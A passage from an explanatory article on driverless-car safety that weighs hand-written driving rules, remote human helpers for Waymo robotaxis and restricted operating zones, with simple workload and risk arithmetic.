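If a car applied this limit beside every parked van, it would drive very slowly through most city streets. It could use the tracking program to apply the strictest limit only beside vans that someone has just gone behind, but this would give less protection to people the car had never detected.

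A method like this could have helped the Waymo that lost sight of a police officer, but the software would also have needed a rule that an order to stop stays in force until someone cancels it. In the simulated roadworks described earlier, planners with hand-written rules outscored those that relied only on learning.

But written rules caused some of the failures too. Uber's engineers wrote the rule that discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions, and a courtesy rule made Waymos drive past school buses. Rules work best when they state a firm limit, such as never entering water of unknown depth, and worst when they conflict with other rules. They also depend on detection, since a program can't keep track of a cyclist that the sensors never detected. Suchan and colleagues tested their method on recorded video, so their results don't show how well it would control a car.

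### People who answer questions

A driverless car can send a question to remote staff in an unclear situation. It keeps using its own sensors while it waits for an answer, according to a Waymo post quoted in NDTV's *Waymo Reveals Its Driverless Cars Are "Guided" By Remote Workers In Philippines*.

Human help can fail in several ways. A car never requests it when the software is confident but wrong, and Avride's filing shows that software can be highly confident about an inaccurate manoeuvre. During San Francisco's power cut, so many Waymos requested help at once that responses came late. In Austin, a worker gave the wrong answer about a school bus and the software accepted it.

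With about 70 people on duty for 3,000 cars, each Waymo worker covers about 43 cars. If each car asks one question an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds, each worker is busy about a third of the time. If a storm raises the rate to three questions per car an hour, each worker gets more than an hour of work every hour, and a queue builds up. Waymo could hire more staff, but most of them would have little to do on an ordinary day.

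About half of these workers are in the Philippines, according to Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi*. A separate team, based only in the United States, deals with collisions and the police. The Straits Times' *Waymo admits its robotaxis call Filipino ‘response agents’ for help* (2026) reports that Senator Markey called the use of overseas staff "a safety issue" at a Senate hearing in February 2026, citing delayed information, unfamiliar roads and the risk of cyberattacks.

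Waymo replied that the workers give guidance and never drive the cars, and that it trains them on American traffic rules. The extra distance probably adds little delay, since an answer already takes several seconds. Unfamiliarity with American roads is a more serious concern, because a worker who has never driven near an American school bus has only the training to rely on. Outsiders would need to know how often the cars send requests for help and how often the answers are wrong to judge how well the arrangement works.

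Remote help is best suited to a car that has stopped or slowed down in a confusing scene, such as an odd arrangement of cones. It can't prevent a sudden swerve, and it could prevent a slower mistake, such as driving into floodwater, only if the software stopped the car and requested help first.

### Keeping cars away from trouble

Companies can also avoid a situation their software handles badly by narrowing the car's operating limits. Waymo, for example, used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from roads likely to flood. This can work on the same day, before engineers understand the fault.

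Its value depends on how well the company can predict the hazard. For road closures,

*entries* = *N* × (1 − *k*) × *f*

where *N* is the number of closures on the cars' usual routes, *k* is the share that the company knows about and avoids, and *f* is the chance that a car drives into a closure it meets. Suppose there are 1,000 closures and the software gets one in 100 wrong. Without any restrictions, the cars would enter ten. If the company knew about 95% of the closures and kept its cars away from them, the expected number would fall to 0.5, a bigger improvement than most software updates could promise.

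But the restrictions don't help with the remaining 5% of closures, which may be the hardest, such as emergency repairs with hastily placed cones. Waymo's cars entered three closed freeway lanes three days after the company tightened its limits. Some hazards are also hard to map, because a company can't predict, for example, which junction will have a police officer directing traffic after a crash.

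Narrow limits also conflict with growth. Waymo was operating in 15 US cities by August 2026, and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that its cars kept meeting new situations for which they had no set response. Each new city has different weather and road layouts, and the company may not learn which places to avoid until a car has got into trouble there.

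Every restriction also makes the service less useful to passengers. A taxi that can't use freeways takes longer to reach the airport, and one that stops running in heavy rain is unavailable when many people want a lift. Cars already on the road when a storm begins still need a safe way to finish their journeys or a safe place to stop.
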